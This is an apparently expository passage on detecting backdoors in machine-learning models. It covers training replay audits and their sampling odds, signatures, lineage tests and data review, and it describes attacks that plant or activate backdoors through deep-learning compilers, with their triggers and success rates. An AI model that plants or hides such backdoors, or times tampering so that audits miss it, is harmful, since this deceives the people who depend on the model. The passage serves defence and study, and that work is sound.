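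A cryptographic proof of training needs no trusted auditor, but it has been much slower. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that took 22 minutes for one training step on 16 images, compared with 6 seconds for their own method.

Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, went further with a library called RepOps, which makes every machine add in the same order, round at the same points and treat extremely small numbers the same way, even where a chip has a faster method. They used it to pretrain a language model with 1.6 billion parameters on 48 GPUs, and published the data, the code and the weights from every hundredth step. Anyone with a consumer graphics card, an ordinary processor or a recent Mac can rerun a step of the training and compare the result bit for bit.

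Training this way cost about five times as much as ordinary optimised training. Partly for that reason, the model was trained on about a tenth as much text as a comparable open model and does worse on standard tests.

No single auditor can afford to rerun everything, so the plan relies on many people checking a step or two each. If they choose at random, $n$ checks of a run with $n$ steps will miss any given step with probability

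$$\left(1-\tfrac1n\right)^n \approx 0.37 ,$$

so more than a third of the run would remain unchecked unless somebody assigned the steps.

Donaghy and colleagues say that auditors can, for the first time, detect backdoors that a trainer planted with undisclosed data. This is true for any training step that someone has checked by replaying it, because even one extra example would normally change the weights. It doesn't apply to poisoned examples in the published dataset, because the replay would reproduce their effect exactly.

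#### Fine-tuning by an outside company

Fine-tuning takes much less work to check than pretraining. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) consider a client who pays another company to train a LoRA adapter. The company records every step, regularly saves the complete state of the training program and seals the record with hashes before it learns which steps the auditor will repeat. The team replayed 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using matching GPUs and software, and the results were identical bit for bit. Running deterministically and keeping these records made training 13% to 50% slower on the 7-billion-parameter models.

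In a full trial on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, training took about six minutes and the audit about two and a half. The team had introduced three faults. The random audit found one, a false figure for the size of an update, and then stopped. Separate targeted checks caught the other two.

Random sampling can easily miss a few bad steps. If $k$ of $N$ steps are false and the auditor picks $s$ of them at random, the chance of picking at least one false step is

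$$1 - \binom{N-k}{s} \Big/ \binom{N}{s} .$$

When auditors pick ten of 200 steps, their chance of picking at least one false step is 5% if there is one, 23% if there are five and 41% if there are ten. Their chance of catching one is higher, because they have to replay the steps from the last saved state to the chosen step and so check those as well. In one test with the state saved every five steps, this raised the chance for five false steps to 55%.

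Xia and colleagues also tried concentrating the audit on steps with unusual figures. With sample sizes they had tuned on known attacks, this cut the audit time by 49% and 67% in two cases where the company had secretly raised the learning rate. It lengthened the audit by 38% for skipped updates, which looked ordinary. A supplier planting a backdoor would presumably try to make the poisoned steps look ordinary too.

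If an adapter trains in six minutes, the client may as well repeat the whole run. A platform could do the same before listing an adapter, the most common kind of shared model part, if the supplier handed over the training data and the platform had the right type of GPU. For suppliers who want to keep their data private, Xia and colleagues point to VFT (2025) and VeriLoRA (2026), which produce cryptographic proofs of LoRA fine-tuning. AFTUNE (2026) instead relies partly on a protected area of the hardware, which the client has to trust.

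### Signatures and lineage tests

Most downloaded model parts come without a record that the recipient could replay. The publisher can still sign the files digitally, which lets anyone check that they came from the holder of the signing key and have not changed since they were signed. This protects against someone who breaks into a download site and replaces a model. A signature does not show what the weights do, and an attacker can easily sign a poisoned model too.

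A signature can also cover the model's provenance, the record of where each part came from and how its makers produced it. Xia and colleagues point out that sealing a record prevents later edits but doesn't make its contents true. Still, if somebody discovers a backdoor, a platform can use the record to find and withdraw the affected model's descendants.

Jia and colleagues proposed a stricter version, a chain of trust in which the proof for a fine-tuned model must come with a proof for the model it started from. Otherwise, someone could take another person's finished model, train it for a few more steps and claim that the weights they started from were a lucky random initialisation. Every proof in the chain has to pass, so the probabilities multiply. If an honest proof passes 99% of the time, a chain of 40 passes only 67% of the time, and some chains of fine-tuned models on Hugging Face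 are nearly that long.

A lineage test checks a model's claimed parentage against its weights. It works because a fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to those of its base, while separately trained models end up far apart. Fang and colleagues repeatedly trained a small image classifier, ResNet-20, on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the random sampling of data. The finished models were on average 71 units apart, although each was only about 55 units from the point where all weights are zero. Two sets of weights of that size at right angles to each other would be 78 units apart, so the models' weights had little in common.

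Such a test can reveal that an adapter's label names the wrong base model, or that a supposedly new model descends from one with a known backdoor. An uploader can disguise the relationship by shuffling the neurons, so a good test has to work regardless of their order. When the weights are not available, ownership fingerprints can serve the same purpose.

### Training a second model for comparison

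Diverse double-compiling exposes a corrupted compiler by using a second, independent one. An equivalent check for models would train a second model on the same data and compare it with the suspect one. Comparing their weights would fail, however, because Fang's measurements show that the weights from two untampered runs can differ almost as much as unrelated sets of numbers.

Wheeler's method works despite such differences because a compiler can produce another compiler, so stage 2 should match the suspect file even though stage 1 doesn't. A sign classifier produces labels, not other classifiers, so it has no second stage that could remove the difference. The nearest equivalent is a model that writes training data for its successor, but two separately trained models would write different data.

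A tester can therefore compare only the classifiers' behaviour, for example by showing both of them ten thousand photographs of signs and counting how often they disagree. If none of the photographs includes the sticker that triggers the backdoor, a backdoored classifier and a clean one will agree on nearly all of them. Two classifiers that learned from the same poisoned data will probably agree on the signs with stickers as well.

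A second model is more useful once the classifier is in service. If the company runs every photograph through both models, and the second learned from clean data, the first stickered stop sign will probably make them disagree, even if nobody knew about the sticker. But ordinary errors also cause disagreements. If each classifier independently misreads 4% of signs, they will disagree on almost 8%, so attacks would make up a tiny share of the alarms.

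Exactly defined arithmetic allows a closer equivalent of Wheeler's test. If the training recipe specifies every rounding and the order of every addition, an independently written training program should produce bit-for-bit identical weights. A match would rule out tampering in either program, unless both contained the same tampering. Gensyn's audit already covers several types of chip, but every version of the arithmetic comes from Gensyn's own library. A proper test would need a second library that someone else wrote from the same specification.

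### Reading data for intent

Even a perfect match only shifts the question from the weights to the training data. In software, the same kind of shift helps because reviewers can usually read source code and work out its purpose. A line that accepts a secret password does so in almost any program that contains it. Training data is harder to review because each example affects the model only through training, in combination with many others. A photograph of a stickered stop sign labelled "speed limit" could help plant a backdoor, but it looks like a clerical error. In subliminal learning, the number lists that passed on a fondness for a particular animal contained nothing a reviewer could object to.

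There is also far too much data for a person to read. OPEN-1B learned from at least 400 billion tokens, or roughly 300 billion words. At 250 words a minute, reading them day and night would take more than 2,000 years. Software can search for suspicious examples, as Lamerton and Roger did with political conversations, but the people using it need some idea of what is suspicious. Xia and colleagues say their audit cannot detect harmful data that the supplier has openly declared.

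Publishing the data is still worthwhile because anyone who later learns of a trigger can search the dataset for it. Hashes published at the time of training prevent the supplier from quietly removing the evidence.

### Backdoors made by compilers

Companies often pass a model through a deep-learning compiler before running it on a phone or server. The compiler rearranges the model's calculations to make them faster on a particular chip. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) altered such a compiler so that it added a backdoor to the models it compiled. This is like half of Thompson's attack, because the compiler corrupts the models it compiles but doesn't copy the corruption into new versions of itself.

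The data, the training code and the weights were all clean, so the checks on training would have found nothing. The attack success rate was 100%, and the backdoor had no effect on ordinary inputs. In one version for text, the trigger was a particular pattern of gaps between uses of the word "and". This pattern does not occur anywhere in Wikipedia, so testers are very unlikely to find it by chance.

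A deep-learning compiler is ordinary software, so the checks for ordinary software apply to it. Its developers can make its build reproducible and test the underlying tools with diverse double-compiling. Someone can then recompile the model with a trusted copy of the compiler and look for differences. However, these checks won't help if an attacker gets malicious code accepted into the compiler's public source, which Clifford and colleagues consider a realistic route. Attackers have already tampered with machine-learning tools. Childress and colleagues cite a December 2022 attack in which someone hijacked a component of the test releases of PyTorch, a widely used training library.

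Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, found that even official, unmodified compilers can activate a dormant backdoor. When a compiler reorders calculations, rounding changes the network's internal numbers slightly. On ordinary image classifiers, the outputs changed by less than about a millionth, and none of the randomly chosen test images got a different label. But an attacker can design the weights so that the network magnifies such a difference into a wrong answer when the trigger is present.

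The team tested this on six models, three compilers and two types of hardware. Before compilation, the trigger worked no better than chance, and four backdoor detectors found nothing. After compilation, the attack succeeded 100% of the time, and the answers to clean inputs did not change.

Rebuilding the compiled program doesn't help against this attack, because the same genuine compiler on the same type of machine can produce the same backdoored result. The fault lies in the weights, so replaying the training could expose a supplier who falsely claimed to have trained the model normally. Testers should also examine the compiled program instead of relying on tests of the original model. A compiler that preserved every rounding step would prevent the attack, but would lose some of the speed gained by compiling.

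Chen and colleagues also searched 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face for accidental cases, and found what they call natural triggers in 31. They started from inputs for which a model's two highest-scoring answers were almost tied, so a tiny change could switch the answer. Nobody planted these triggers, and almost any classifier will have some inputs close to a tie. They are closer to accidental flaws than to backdoors, although an attacker might be able to use them.

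Childress and colleagues warn that a malicious circuit in an AI chip could reactivate a backdoor that developers had disabled, and no analysis of the software would reveal the circuit.

### Which check catches which problem

Replaying the training can help even when neither parent has the behaviour. MergeBackdoor trains its two parents together towards an unusual goal, so the supplier would have to either publish code that reveals this or declare ordinary training that doesn't reproduce the weights. The table assumes that the tester has the recipe for each merge and, for replays, the data and suitable hardware. The behavioural tests it lists can succeed only if the tester finds any trigger the behaviour needs.

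| Problem | Checks that can catch it | Checks that miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody swaps the merged file after its release | Verifying the signature; rerunning the merge | Replaying the parents' training |
| A parent contains a backdoor from undeclared training | Replaying that parent's training in full; testing the parent's behaviour | Verifying the signature; rerunning the merge |
| The declared training data contain poisoned examples | Searching the data; testing the model's behaviour | Verifying the signature; rerunning the merge; replaying the training |
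| A corrupted build tool adds a backdoor | Repeating the build with an independent, trusted tool; testing the finished program | Verifying the signature; repeating the build with the same tool |
| A genuine compiler activates a dormant backdoor | Testing the compiled program; replaying the training, if the supplier misdescribed it | Testing the uncompiled model; verifying the compiler |
| Two parents produce a backdoor only when merged | Testing the merged model; replaying both parents' training, if the supplier misdescribed it | Verifying the signature; rerunning the merge; testing each parent separately |
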